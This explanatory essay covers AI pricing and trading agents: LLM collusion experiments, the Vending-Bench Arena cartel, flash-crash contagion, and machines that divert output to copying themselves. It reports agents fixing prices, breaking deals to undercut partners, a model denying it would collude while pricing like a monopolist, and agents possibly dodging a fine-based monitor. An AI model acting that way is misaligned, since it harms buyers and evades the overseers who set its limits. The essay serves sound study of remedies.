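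2. Overnight the other agent responds with a cut of its own, and the two undercut each other until the price reaches 85. Each shop now earns 25 a day.
3. Every day at 85 costs the first shop 170 compared with staying at 119. By the end of the third day, it has lost more than it gained.
4. Agents that have been through this, or that expect it, leave the price at 119.

The shops can keep prices high without exchanging messages, but only if they give weight to future profit and can see each other's prices. An agent that counts only today's profit would cut its price to gain the 185. High prices are also easier to sustain when there are few shops. With five, each earns only 78 a day at a price of 119, so a shop that cuts its price gains 302 at first, then earns 68 a day less during the price war. The cut doesn't become a net loss until the sixth day.

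Software makes collusion easier by responding faster to price changes. If one shop cuts its price and a rival's agent matches the cut within minutes, the first shop gains only a few minutes of extra sales, so it has little reason to cut.

### Programs that learned to collude

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, measured how close sellers come to a monopoly with a profit-gain index:

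$$\Delta = \frac{\pi - \pi_N}{\pi_M - \pi_N}$$

Here $\pi$ is the sellers' actual profit, $\pi_N$ is what they would earn in competition, and $\pi_M$ is what they would earn if one owner controlled them all. The index is 0 under competition and 1 under monopoly.

The sellers in that study used Q-learning, an older technique in which a program tries different prices, keeps a score for each and gradually settles on those that earn the most over time. Two such programs usually reached an index of about 0.7 to 0.9. When one cut its price, the other punished it with a cut of its own, which faded over several rounds. But the programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn this, so a shop that changed its prices once a day would have needed centuries. Many economists therefore doubted that such programs would raise prices together in practice.

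### Language models skip the training

A language model doesn't need separate training for each market. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer had two GPT-4 agents run competing firms for 300 rounds. Each agent saw past prices and its own sales and profits, and could leave notes for itself, but it didn't know how demand depended on price and couldn't contact its rival. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit, and they didn't mention collusion or price wars.

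The researchers tried two versions of the instructions that differed by a few lines. The first repeated that the agent should not do anything to undermine profitability, and the second pointed out that pricing below a competitor usually sells more. Both versions led to prices above the competitive level, but the first led to much higher prices and to profits close to a monopoly's. The point about undercutting was not new information to the agents. When the researchers asked agents with the first version whether undercutting sells more, they said yes 20 times out of 20.

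In February 2026 the team repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2, using the first version. Each firm earned 27.19 a round on average, compared with 22.29 under competition and 33.75 under monopoly, so

$$\Delta = \frac{27.19 - 22.29}{33.75 - 22.29} = \frac{4.90}{11.46} \approx 0.43$$

The median profit gives an index of 0.60, so a few runs with tough competition must have pulled the average down. Buyers paid 1.79 on average, 22% more than the competitive price of 1.47. Some would also go without, since the experiment's demand formula predicts that the two firms would sell 94 units a round at the competitive price and 73 at the monopoly price.

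The agents' notes partly explain the markup. The agents rarely mentioned price wars in them, but when they did, they nearly always wrote that they should avoid one. To test whether such notes affected prices, the researchers went back to earlier points in the GPT-4 runs and replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The agent's next price rose by about 5% of a monopolist's markup. Sentences about undercutting lowered it by a similar amount. A single sentence therefore explains only a small part of the markup.

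The agents' punishments were mild. With the first version of the instructions, an agent whose rival cut its price by 1.00 lowered its own by about 0.10 in the next round. A response that small would hardly deter anyone in the shoe example. High prices may therefore depend more on agents expecting a price war than on actual retaliation.

### How much depends on the setup

These markets are very simple, with two sellers and one product each. Fish and colleagues found that the result held under random changes in demand and differences in quality, but other changes affect it more.

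One factor is the model. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1. Prices exceeded the competitive level in 76% of runs with the first version of the instructions, but in only 29% with the second. The average price with the second version was below the competitive level.

*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) varied the sellers instead, using agents based on DeepSeek-R1. The "patient" agents in the table were told to maximise long-term profit, and the "impatient" ones short-term profit.

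| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |
| One patient and one impatient agent | 10% |
| One agent with more market data than the other | 7% |
| A patient agent and a Q-learning program that keeps learning | 8% |
| A larger and a smaller model, both patient | 21% |

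Most of this matches the arithmetic of the shoe shops, except that three sellers raised prices further than two, although they took longer. Five sellers failed to collude within the experiment, which is reassuring for big online marketplaces but less so for places with few sellers, such as a town with two pharmacies.

How a firm connects the model to its prices can matter as much as the model itself. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) studied a market in which the cheapest seller gets every customer. Older learning algorithms mostly competed until prices were close to cost, although one stayed near the maximum price when it played against itself. Those that learned only from their own profits took between 100,000 and 10 million rounds to settle, or ten weeks to 19 years at one price change a minute.

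Language-model agents that saw the full list of past prices and set a new price every round kept prices high. Agents that instead saw a summary of past results and chose a mix of prices for the next 25 rounds ended up close to the competitive price. The second arrangement is cheaper to run because it calls the model less often, so sellers of low-value goods may well prefer it. It also earned more than the older algorithms by undercutting them while they were still learning. The first sellers to adopt language models could therefore lower prices until their rivals adopt them too.

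### Cartels at the vending machines

Agents in a real market could also send each other messages. In Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation by Andon Labs, the firm behind the AI-run shops in San Francisco and Stockholm, each agent runs a vending machine at the same location for a simulated year. According to TechFeed, the agents can email each other, trade and transfer money, and are scored only on their final bank balance. Futurism reports that Claude Opus 4.6 formed a cartel to fix prices.

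In a July 2026 round with newer models, three agents each bought drinks for $1.50 a bottle, according to TechCrunch's account, quoted in Reece (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell for less than $2.15. When the others agreed, it charged $2.14, giving up one cent of a 65-cent margin for the chance to take nearly all the customers.

Claude Opus 5 also made and broke deals, 11 in total according to *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* (2026). That article reports that the model won with $11,182. But TechFeed gives that figure as the model's average in a different test, without competitors, and places it second in the Arena with about $7,000, behind Sol's $7,400.

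An explicit deal like this would be illegal between human-run businesses. It was also fragile, but buyers gain little if the agent that breaks the deal undercuts the cartel's price by one cent. The game can't show how the same models would behave for an owner who also told them to obey the law, because it scores them only on money.

### German petrol stations

The best evidence from a real market is older and involves simpler software. Assad, Clark and colleagues studied German petrol stations in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2024). According to Keppo and colleagues, the study found that pricing software increased margins only where all the local competitors adopted it. In the study's 2020 working-paper version, margins in places with just two stations rose by 28% if both adopted the software and didn't change if only one did.

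The pattern fits tacit collusion much better than it fits improved demand prediction, which should also have helped a station that adopted the software alone. However, the data contain only prices and don't show how the software set them.

There is no comparable study of language models, because companies have only recently begun to price with them. Fish and colleagues name Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Alibaba's second-hand marketplace Xianyu among companies that have adopted generative AI for pricing. They also cite Adams and colleagues, who found that firms that adopted AI pricing of any kind increased their markups faster than others. Collusion could explain this, but so could each firm pricing better on its own.

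### Would buyers' agents bring prices down?

A person might check two shops before buying shoes, but an agent can check all of them, so a seller that cut its price would win more customers. With buyers searching harder, a seller gains more from a price cut if its rival doesn't respond, but the rival also has more reason to respond quickly. In the market that Bichler and colleagues studied, some language-model agents kept prices high even though every sale went to the cheapest seller.

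Private haggling might work better. If the buyer's agent gets the shoes for 100 in a conversation that the other shop can't see, that shop doesn't know there is a discount to punish. In experiments by Keppo and colleagues, giving one seller less data reduced the markup from 22% to 7%, which suggests that hidden discounts would make collusion harder.

This only helps people whose agents haggle well, and agents have biases that sellers can exploit. All the pricing experiments above used a formula or a simulation in place of real buyers, so nobody has yet tested capable buying agents against selling agents that keep prices high.

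### Telling agents not to collude

The simplest remedy is to instruct agents not to collude, but tests of this have had conflicting results. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) used a Cournot market, in which firms choose how much to produce and the total determines the price. Two firms could each make two goods. Collusion here means dividing the market, with each firm concentrating on one good and leaving the other to its rival. *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) had already found that language-model agents do this without being told to.

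Severe collusion occurred in 50% of 90 runs without any rules and in 44.4% with a written ban in the agents' instructions, which is not a reliable improvement. The ban seemed to help when both firms used Grok-4 Fast, but when both used GPT-5 Mini, the average collusion score rose from 2.93 to 3.60 on a scale from 0 to 4. Yet Keppo and colleagues report that GPT-5 Mini responded to an instruction to avoid collusion in their price-setting market. Garra found that a warning lowered prices but left some above the competitive level.

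Even instructions that should work in theory can fail. Fish and colleagues told agents to prefer earlier profits to later ones, which should make a price cut more attractive. Prices hardly changed, and the agents mentioned price wars 1.7 times as often in their plans. Asking the model doesn't help either. GPT-4, which priced like a monopolist, answered "No" when the researchers asked whether it would lead them to collude.

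### Different agents, and more of them

Sellers may find it harder to coordinate if they use different agents rather than identical ones, but this depends on how the agents differ. In experiments by Keppo and colleagues, mixing planning horizons, data or types of algorithm reduced prices, but mixing a large and a small model didn't. The larger model set a high price and the smaller one followed.

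Models from different companies colluded about as much as identical ones in the Cournot market. Bichler and colleagues found that agents with different setups could settle into a pattern where one keeps its price high and the other sells just below it, with both prices well above cost. A rule that made competing shops buy their AI from different companies would therefore probably do little to prevent collusion.

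Adding sellers looks more promising. In Garra's experiments, a third seller that set its prices at random lowered prices more than any other remedy, to below the competitive benchmark for that market. However, the tests used one model and a budget of about $100. In a real market, someone would also have to supply the extra seller with goods and cover its losses.

### Rewarding the seller that cuts its price

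A platform can also make price cuts more profitable. *Platform Design When Sellers Use Pricing Algorithms* (Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest, 2023) simulates a marketplace that displays the cheapest sellers more prominently. In a stronger version, a seller that cuts its price also gets an advantage in later rounds, so its rival can't win the customers back just by matching the cut. In the shoe example, the shop that cut its price would keep more than half of the customers after the other responded, which would weaken the threat of a price war.

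These simulations used Q-learning programs, and Keppo and colleagues warn that language models may need different rules. The platform must also want lower prices, but one that takes a percentage of each sale may earn more when prices are high.

### Monitoring and fines

Punishing collusion has worked best in simulations so far. The condition that Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues give for it is

$$pS \ge \Delta\pi$$

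where $p$ is the probability of a penalty, $S$ is its cost to the firm, and $\Delta\pi$ is the extra profit from colluding. Each shoe shop earns 170 a day more at 119 than at 85. If an authority has a one in ten chance of catching it on a given day, the penalty has to be at least 1,700. A fine of one day's profit, 195, would work only if the authority caught the shop almost nine days out of ten.

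In the experiment, an ordinary program checked each round for signs that the firms had divided the market. It first warned a firm, then fined it 35%, 75% and finally 100% of the round's profit, with a minimum fine of $200, and suspended it as a last resort. A firm that went back to competing could earn credits to reduce its fines. Severe collusion fell to 5.6% of runs, and average collusion fell for every model and every pair of models.

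The program still had to warn or fine an agent in 81 of the 90 runs, so most agents didn't obey the rules from the start. A bigger problem is that it detected collusion with much the same measures the researchers used to score the result, so the agents may have learned to avoid the pattern that triggered fines without competing much harder. Their total profit fell by 16%, but some of that drop came from the fines, so it is hard to tell how much buyers would have gained. The researchers also warn that firms could learn to stay just below the thresholds.

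A real authority would find this harder, because the thresholds came partly from a calculation of what competition would look like. The researchers knew every simulated firm's costs and exactly how buyers respond to prices, but an authority would have to estimate both for actual shoe shops.

The size of the penalty should also depend on the price. If a cartel faces the same fine at a price of 100 as at 119, the fine gives it no reason to charge less than 119. Garra cites a model by the economist Joseph Harrington in which fixed fines don't change the price a cartel eventually settles on, but damages that grow with the overcharge do. When Garra deducted these expected damages from the agents' profits, prices came close to the competitive level, even when the agents were given the instructions that had led to higher prices. No authority appears to have tried either system on real pricing agents.

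### What the law covers

Competition law mainly prohibits agreements. This is true of both the Sherman Act, the main US statute, and California's Cartwright Act, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *California’s Antitrust Law Amendments Kick In, Targeting Algorithmic Pricing*. Two agents that independently keep shoes at 119 have not obviously agreed to anything. The vending-machine agents did make agreements, and their owners would find it hard to blame the software. Fish and colleagues quote a US Justice Department official who said in 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance."

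In the best-known US case, the Justice Department and several states accused RealPage, whose software recommends rents, of using landlords' confidential information to align prices. RealPage agreed to settle in November 2025, and a federal judge approved the deal in May 2026 (Dixon, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*, 2026). MLex's *RealPage settlement with US DOJ, states gets final approval* (2026) reports that the company will stop using competitors' nonpublic data to determine rents. According to ProPublica, it must also remove or redesign features that limit rent decreases. It must accept a monitor for three years, according to Reuters' *Realpage agrees to limit data collecting to settle DOJ rental price fixing* (2025). Reed Smith, a law firm, says the settlement lasts seven years but could end after four.

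Courts have also approved settlements with landlords that used the software, including Greystar in March 2026 (Fowler, 2026, *Judge OKs Greystar Deal In DOJ's RealPage Price-Fixing Suit*). These settlements may stop firms from pooling private data, but the agents in the experiments by Fish and colleagues raised prices using only their rival's public prices and their own results.

California's AB 325, in force since 1 January 2026, covers algorithms in every industry. Its definition of a common pricing algorithm, quoted by the law firm Lathrop GPM, includes any technology that two or more people use and that draws on competitor data to influence a price. Two shops whose agents run on the same model and read each other's prices might meet that definition. But a violation also requires a conspiracy or coercion, so the law probably prohibits little that wasn't already illegal, according to Mondaq.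 Still, in *California’s Algorithmic Pricing Antitrust Amendments to the Cartwright Act Take Effect* (2026), Morgan Lewis expects that plaintiffs will find it easier to get past the first stage of a lawsuit, at least in state courts.

EU and UK law also prohibit "concerted practices", a broader category than agreements, but firms may still adapt independently to what their rivals charge. Under the European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors, a firm is liable for illegal pricing by an algorithm it controls, but the guidelines don't make tacit collusion illegal.

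The UK's competition authority can also investigate a whole market and impose remedies even if nobody has broken the law. In 2014 its predecessor, the Competition Commission, concluded after a two-year inquiry that Britain's largest cement producers were coordinating without an explicit agreement. Its remedies included restricting the letters they sent customers to announce price increases. An inquiry into pricing agents could similarly limit how quickly they respond to each other or which data they see, but firms might replace those agents several times before the inquiry finished.

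## How fast agent trading can spread a crisis, and how it could be contained

When trading agents all start selling at once, a crash can begin and end within half an hour. That leaves no time for a response as slow as a competition inquiry into pricing agents, which could take two years.

### Why a small fall grows

An agent that sees a share price drop often can't tell why. The seller may know something bad about the company, or may only need cash. If agents treat every drop as bad news and sell, their sales cause the next drop.

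Suppose buyers have offered to take 100 shares at each whole-dollar price, so every 100 shares sold lower the price by a dollar. Agents sell 50 shares for each dollar the price falls. If an investor who needs cash sells 200 shares, the price falls by 2 dollars. The agents respond by selling 100 shares, which lowers the price by another dollar, then 50 shares, which lowers it by 50 cents, and so on. In total, the price falls by 4 dollars, twice as much as it would have from the investor's sale alone.

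More generally, if each fall of one dollar leads to sales that lower the price by a further $r$ dollars, a first fall of $d$ dollars grows to

$$d + dr + dr^2 + \dots = \frac{d}{1-r}$$

as long as $r$ is below 1. In the example $r$ is 0.5. At 0.9, the investor's 2 dollars would become 20, and at 1 or above the fall would continue until new buyers turned up.

Similar agents raise $r$ because more of them sell at the same moment, and a shortage of buyers raises it too. If half the buyers in the example withdrew their offers, selling 50 shares would be enough to lower the price by a dollar, and $r$ would double to 1. (Traders call a market liquid when it can absorb a lot of selling without much change in price.) Speed makes a fall worse because the bargain hunters who could stop it need time to check whether the bad news is real. If the agents finish selling within seconds, the bargain hunters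 buy too late to stop the fall.

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

Something close to this happened in 2010, among programs far simpler than today's AI agents. Staff of the two US market regulators, the SEC and the CFTC, reconstructed what happened in the SEC's *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings*, released that September.

The crash began in E-mini futures, contracts whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies. Investors were already nervous about Greek government debt. By 2:30 p.m. in New York, standing offers to buy E-minis had shrunk from nearly $6 billion that morning to $2.65 billion.

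| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | A mutual fund company starts selling 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion, as protection against a fall in the shares it owns |
| 2:41 to 2:44 | High-frequency traders, who had built up about 3,300 contracts, sell about 2,000 of them, and the price falls 3% |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | High-frequency traders pass contracts rapidly among themselves, and the price falls another 1.7% |
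| 2:45:28 | The exchange pauses E-mini trading for five seconds |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the price soon starts to recover |
| 2:45 to 3:00 | Some individual shares collapse, a few of them to a penny |
| About 3:00 | Most shares are back near their earlier prices |

The fund company used a program set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. The sale took 20 minutes. An earlier sale of the same number of contracts, by human traders and programs that took price into account, had taken the company more than five hours.

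The program's 9% rule was based on the assumption that heavy trading meant plenty of buyers. In the 14 seconds before the pause, high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. Under the rule, that activity alone allowed the program to sell up to about 2,400 more contracts. By then, offers to buy had fallen to $58 million, less than 1% of the morning's level.

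The fall spread to shares because other traders could profit by buying the cheaper futures and selling the matching shares. Many firms that normally stand ready to buy shares had programmed their systems to stop after a sharp price move. Some of these firms returned with worse offers, and a significant number withdrew altogether. People who had given orders to sell at any price then sold to whoever was left. Some of them sold at "stub quotes", placeholder offers of as little as a penny that firms post only because they must quote a price.

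More than 20,000 trades went through at prices at least 60% above or below those of a few minutes earlier. Many came from small investors, including some who had placed stop-loss orders to sell if prices fell. CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) reports that the Dow Jones index dropped nearly 1,000 points, briefly erasing $1 trillion in market value. The exchanges cancelled the most extreme trades that evening, and the main indices closed about 3% down.

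Such badly wrong prices did little harm to production because no factory could change its plans in 20 minutes. A factory whose agent orders inputs and plans output by the minute might change its plans that quickly, so similar pricing errors could do more harm.

### Did high-frequency traders cause it?

Neither high-frequency traders, whom many people blame for the crash, nor slower middlemen could have absorbed a sale of 75,000 contracts. *The Flash Crash*, a 2017 paper by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, uses records of every E-mini trade on the day of the crash and the three days before. It classifies 16 of more than 15,000 accounts as high-frequency traders. These 16 made about a third of all trades by volume on normal days, but together they never held more than about 4,000 contracts. The slower middlemen never held more than about 1,500.

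The high-frequency traders also behaved as usual. They bought a little, held it briefly and sold it, but on this day their selling coincided with a further large fall in the price. The statistical link between their purchases and the price stayed the same during the fall, while the link for slower middlemen changed. In a 2014 draft, Kirilenko and colleagues wrote that high-frequency traders "did not cause the Flash Crash, but contributed to it". In the published version, they were more cautious and limited their claim to the finding that these traders' behaviour didn't change.

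The official report attributes the start of the crash to the fund company's sale. Nanex, a market data firm, disputes this, arguing that the company never sent orders that would trade immediately and only waited for buyers. A later study by Menkveld and Yueshen found that half of the company's orders did trade immediately.

Tomašev and colleagues say automated trading algorithms triggered the crash. That is right if the fund company's selling program counts as an automated trading algorithm, but it was crude compared with the high-frequency traders' programs. Banning fast trading would not have prevented the large sale, and it would have removed some of the first buyers.

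### Do language models follow the crowd?

In February 2025 Michael Barr, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, warned that generative AI could lead to herding, with AI traders behaving alike, and amplify market swings, according to Treasury & Risk's *AI's Speed Presents Risks to Financial Markets* (2025). Research published by the Federal Reserve later that year suggested the opposite.

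Herding can be quite rational. Suppose each trader has a private hint about whether a share is overpriced, and hints are right 70% of the time. The first two traders sell. The third has a hint that the share is fine, but the two sales suggest two hints against it, so the third trader sells too. So does everyone after that, whatever their own hints. Economists call this an information cascade. If hints are independent, the first two are both wrong 9% of the time, and the whole crowd then follows them into a mistake. (In a real market the price falls with each sale, which makes buying more attractive and a cascade harder to start.)

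*Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (Hansen and Lee, 2025) repeated a classic experiment of this kind with language models in place of finance professionals. According to *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026), the models followed their own hint 61 to 97% of the time, compared with 46 to 51% for people. Cascades occurred in 0 to 9% of the models' decisions and about 20% of people's.

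When Hansen and Lee explicitly guided the agents towards maximising profit, they could get them to herd in cases where copying others was profitable. The agents still missed most of those chances, and they also copied others more often when it wasn't profitable. Owners of real trading agents will nearly always want profit, so these results may be more relevant than those without the guidance.

Experiments on bubbles, in which traders bid an asset far above its value, also favoured the models at first. *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) reports that models mostly kept the price near the asset's value in a market game that has often led people into booms and crashes. GPT-3.5 inflated the price, and Mistral's model and Grok 2 raised it modestly, but all three rises were weaker than is common among people. Most of the models also forecast prices better than people did.

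Those models are now old, and work from 2026 is less reassuring. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) replaced the trading programs in a simulated market with language models of varying ability. The more advanced the models were, the more they tended to fail at the same time to push a wrong price back towards the asset's value. *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026) describes human-like habits in a market made up only of AI traders, and suggests that the models learned them from human writing about finance.

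These results don't necessarily conflict, because they measure different things. Hansen and Lee tested whether agents copy each other, and each agent had its own hint. Agents that never copy anyone can still all sell together if they misread the same news in the same way. In forecasting tests, errors of agents on the same model had a correlation of 0.68. With that correlation, the first two traders in the example would both be wrong

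$$0.3^2 + 0.68 \times 0.3 \times 0.7 \approx 0.23$$

or 23% of the time, instead of 9%.

Mixing models may not solve the problem either. *Machine Spirits* (2026) notes that real markets will combine models from several companies with human traders, and that differences between strategies can also cause instability. The flash crash fits this, since it involved a slow seller, fast middlemen and traders who bought futures and sold shares.

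The biggest gap in the evidence is about whether agents herd more once a market is under stress. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* points out that none of the experiments so far has tested this. It also argues that rational and irrational herding do equal damage in a crash.

### Open and sealed agent economies

If agents can't be relied on to avoid crises, the next best option is to keep those crises from spreading to everyone else. Tomašev and colleagues classify agent economies by whether somebody designed them or they arose by accident, and by their permeability, which is how much events in the agent economy can affect the human economy and vice versa. The markets described earlier include examples of all four combinations.

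| | Permeable | Sealed, or nearly so |
|---|---|---|
| Designed | Anthropic's office market, in which agents traded people's belongings | The vending-machine simulation |
| Arose by accident | Agents buying web services with tokens worth a dollar each | Agents that can't shop because fraud filters turn them away |

Tomašev and colleagues think we are heading toward an economy that arises by accident and is fully permeable, which is the existing economy with AI agents in it. Permeability is a matter of degree, and it was very high between futures and shares on 6 May 2010. In four and a half minutes, E-mini futures fell by more than 5%, and a large fund that tracks the same index fell by more than 6%.

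Trade between the two markets spread the fall from futures to shares. Stopping that trade would have protected shares, but futures prices would then have drifted away from share prices, and investors could no longer have used one to insure the other. An agent economy has the same problem. Tomašev and colleagues accept that "a fully impermeable sandbox would be useless", since agents have to deal with people and ordinary businesses to be useful.

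Permeability also depends on how much of the economy agents handle. A failure among agents that place 1% of pharmacies' orders is a nuisance, but if they place 80%, patients go without medicine, no matter how carefully the agents' money is kept separate from everyone else's.

### Money that only agents use

One way to make an agent economy less permeable is to give agents a currency of their own. They would trade in it at high speed, and people could exchange it for ordinary money only under certain rules and with some human oversight. (Tomašev and colleagues also suggest giving every user an equal amount of it, for reasons of fairness.)

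Suppose agents hold 100 million credits, each worth a dollar, and an exchange converts at most 1% of them into dollars a day. If the agents panic and all try to cash out, the exchange pays out at most $1 million on the first day, and its staff have time to find out what went wrong.

The limit doesn't protect anyone who already holds credits. A power company that has supplied electricity for 500,000 credits still has to pay its workers in dollars, and it may have to wait in the queue while the credits lose value. Everyone knows about the queue, so at the first sign of trouble each agent has a reason to join it before the others, which could start the kind of run the limit was meant to contain.

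Agents are not moving in this direction. Under x402, they nearly always pay in USDC, so when an agent loses a token, its owner loses a dollar.

### Tests before entry

Tomašev and colleagues expect some high-risk sectors to require agents to pass tests in a sealed environment before they deal with the real economy, while low-risk sectors may not need this. Such tests could catch an agent that exceeds its budget or one that ignores prices when it sells, as the program of 2010 did.

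Tests of single agents are less likely to catch problems that arise when many agents trade together. On 6 May each program more or less did what its owner had set it up to do. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* argues that agents that perform well individually can still behave badly as a group, in ways that no test of one agent would reveal. A useful test would have to put thousands of copies of an agent into one market, along with the other models they are likely to meet, and then remove the buyers. Testers would also have to repeat it whenever a company updated its model.

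The test environment also has to be actually sealed. Tomašev and colleagues note that agents which exploit others in a sealed environment do no harm outside it, but in a permeable one the same behaviour is fraud with real victims.

Another suggestion is to write instructions that make agents trade more calmly. *Dissecting AI Trading* found that prompts could control its traders' behaviour, and proposed that regulators use such prompts as "cognitive guardrails". But written bans on collusion had mixed results with pricing agents, and a trader who expects everyone else's agents to keep their holdings during a panic gains by letting his own sell first.

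### Stopping the market

Agents can make thousands of decisions before a person has read one, so Tomašev and colleagues want safeguards set up in advance. Exchanges already use one such safeguard, the automatic trading halt.

The halt of 6 May is encouraging. The E-mini exchange's system was designed to pause trading when a chain of automatic sell orders would move the price by more than 6 index points. During the five-second pause, traders could place, change or cancel orders, but no trades took place. Some of the selling pressure eased, more buyers appeared, and the price steadied soon after trading resumed. The timing suggests that the pause helped, though the price might have recovered anyway, and there is no comparison case for a single event.

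The halts also had side effects. The worst prices in individual shares came after the futures had begun to recover, partly because many firms' private systems had stopped buying at the same time. A pause in all trading gives buyers time to return, but when only some buyers pause, selling continues with fewer buyers in the market.

Regulators responded by introducing pauses that stop trading in a single share across the market when its price moves too far. Later in May 2010, the SEC told Congress that it was working on these limits with the exchanges. Flash events continued, and Kirilenko and colleagues mention one in US government bonds in October 2014.

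Cancelling trades afterwards also has a drawback. Benzinga's *SEC Report Lessons Learned from the Flash Crash* quotes the official finding that traders may be less willing to buy when they don't know which trades will stand. This happened on the day of the crash, when some firms feared that cancellations would leave them with only one side of a deal. If agents pay through a blockchain, no exchange could cancel their payments.

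Halts would also do more harm in markets for goods. An investor loses little by waiting five minutes to sell a share, but if agents order most of a city's food or medicine, a long halt would cause a shortage. Such a market would need a way to let urgent orders through.

### Trading in batches

A batch auction removes the advantage of being slightly faster. The exchange collects all the orders that arrive in a short interval, such as a second, and fills them together at one price.

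Suppose buyers have offered to take 100 shares each at 100, 99 and 98 dollars. Agents send orders to sell 300 shares at any price, and half a second later somebody offers to buy 200 at 100. In continuous trading, the agents' orders go through immediately, and the price drops to 98 before the new buyer arrives. Other agents see 98 and may start to sell. In a one-second batch auction, the exchange finds 300 shares for sale and buyers for 300 at 100, so the price doesn't move.

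Budish, Cramton and Shim proposed frequent batch auctions in 2015 to counter "sniping", in which a fast trader buys from a slower one who hasn't updated an old offer. Kirilenko and colleagues found a pattern consistent with sniping in the three days before the 2010 flash crash. High-frequency traders made 34% of all purchases that took up a standing offer, but 58% of those made just before the price rose. Traders who expect to lose this way have a reason to offer less, which leaves the market less liquid when a large sale comes.

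The E-mini market reopened after its pause with a batch auction like this, the same kind that opens trading every morning. Because the recovery followed both the pause and the auction, nobody can say how much each contributed.

A batch auction can't create buyers, though. If nobody had offered to buy the extra 200 shares within the second, the price would have fallen to 98 either way. In the 13 minutes before the pause, investors sold about 30,000 more E-mini contracts than other investors bought. One-second batches would have left nearly all of that gap. Longer batches would give buyers more time to appear, but everyone would have to wait longer to trade.

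All of these tools depend on someone being able to apply them to the whole market. The five-second pause covered every E-mini trade because a single exchange handled them all. Shares trade on many exchanges, and a study by Madhavan found that the funds that hit stub quotes on 6 May tended to be those whose trading was most scattered. Agents' trading is spread even more widely, across shops, payment companies and blockchains. Tomašev and colleagues call permeability a collective property that no single actor controls. A platform that slowed its agents down on its own would probably lose them to one that didn't.

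## How production for machines could crowd out production for people

The crash of 2010 lasted half an hour, and everyone watching could see that something was wrong. An economy could also stop serving people's needs over many years while its markets stayed calm. In the earlier example of electricity and chips, people lost their appliances because a machine with its own money outbid them. *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024) describes an economy in which people end up with nothing even though they own all the firms and no machine has any money.

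### A machine that copies itself slightly too often

In the model, a machine is a piece of hardware plus the software that runs it. It turns electricity into output, which can be either consumer goods or new machines. The software puts the first $h$ units of output into copies of the machine and anything beyond that into consumer goods. Each copy runs the same software. A machine lasts for one round of production, so it has to make one copy to replace itself.

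Firms buy machines and choose only how much electricity to give them. They can't change the machines' software, but they can cut off the power, which Ely and Szentes consider a best case for humans. The supply of electricity is fixed, and people live on the money they earn by selling it.

Ely and Szentes leave the production formula general. For a simple example, suppose that $H$ machines and $E$ units of electricity produce

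$$\frac{4HE}{H+E}$$

units of output, and that there is one unit of electricity. (One "machine" could stand for a million real ones.)

| Machines | Output | Needed to replace the machines | Left for people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 0.5 | 0.83 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2.67 | 2 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |

People are best off with one machine, because a second would have to share the same electricity. It would add only 0.67 units of output, but replacing it would take 1 unit.

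The market can reach this state on its own. In this state, a machine, a unit of electricity and a unit of consumer goods each cost 1. A firm pays 2 for a machine and its electricity, sells one copy of the machine and one unit of goods for a total of 2, and breaks even.

Now suppose a copying error creates a machine that makes 1.1 copies of itself and 0.9 units of consumer goods. This machine is self-promoting, meaning it diverts more output to copies of itself than efficient production requires. Its owner still takes in 2 and has no reason to complain. If buyers can't tell the copies from ordinary machines, the copies get just as much electricity, and each makes another 1.1. After 50 generations, there are $1.1^{50} \approx 117$ of them for every one at the start.

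If the error began in one machine in a million and firms always divided the electricity evenly, people would notice very little for a long time.

| Generation | Self-promoting machines, as a share of all machines | Consumption |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.01% | 1.00 |
| 100 | 1.4% | 1.00 |
| 130 | 19% | 0.95 |
| 140 | 38% | 0.79 |
| 145 | 50% | 0.56 |
| 150 | 62% | 0.11 |

As the machines multiply, each gets less electricity and produces less. They make copies of themselves before they make consumer goods, so the whole loss comes out of consumer goods. The number of machines levels off at three, when each has just enough electricity to replace itself. Output is then 3, which is 50% more than at the start, and consumption is zero.

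Nobody gains from this. In the paper's version of the end state, the prices of machines and electricity have also fallen to zero, so people have no income. Giving a machine more electricity wouldn't get them consumer goods, because the surviving machines use any extra output to make more copies of themselves. An ordinary machine would survive among them, but it wouldn't spread unless firms could recognise it and give it more electricity.

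### What buyers can see

Ely and Szentes prove three results, which differ in how much buyers know about a machine's software.

With full transparency, each kind of machine has its own price, and every equilibrium is efficient. A low enough price can also stop a self-promoting machine from spreading. At a price of zero, the 1.1 machine's copies are worthless. Its owner would earn 0.9 from the consumer goods and pay 1 for the electricity, so the owner would do better to leave the machine unplugged. At half price, the copies would bring in 0.55, and running the machine would still be profitable. The owner would unplug it only if the price fell below about 0.09. The theorem proves that such prices exist, but not that a market would reach them.

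When buyers can't observe anything about the machines, all machines sell at the same price. The economy then has two kinds of equilibrium, an efficient one and one with zero consumption. Only the zero-consumption kind is stable, meaning that a small number of unusual machines can't grow to displace the rest.

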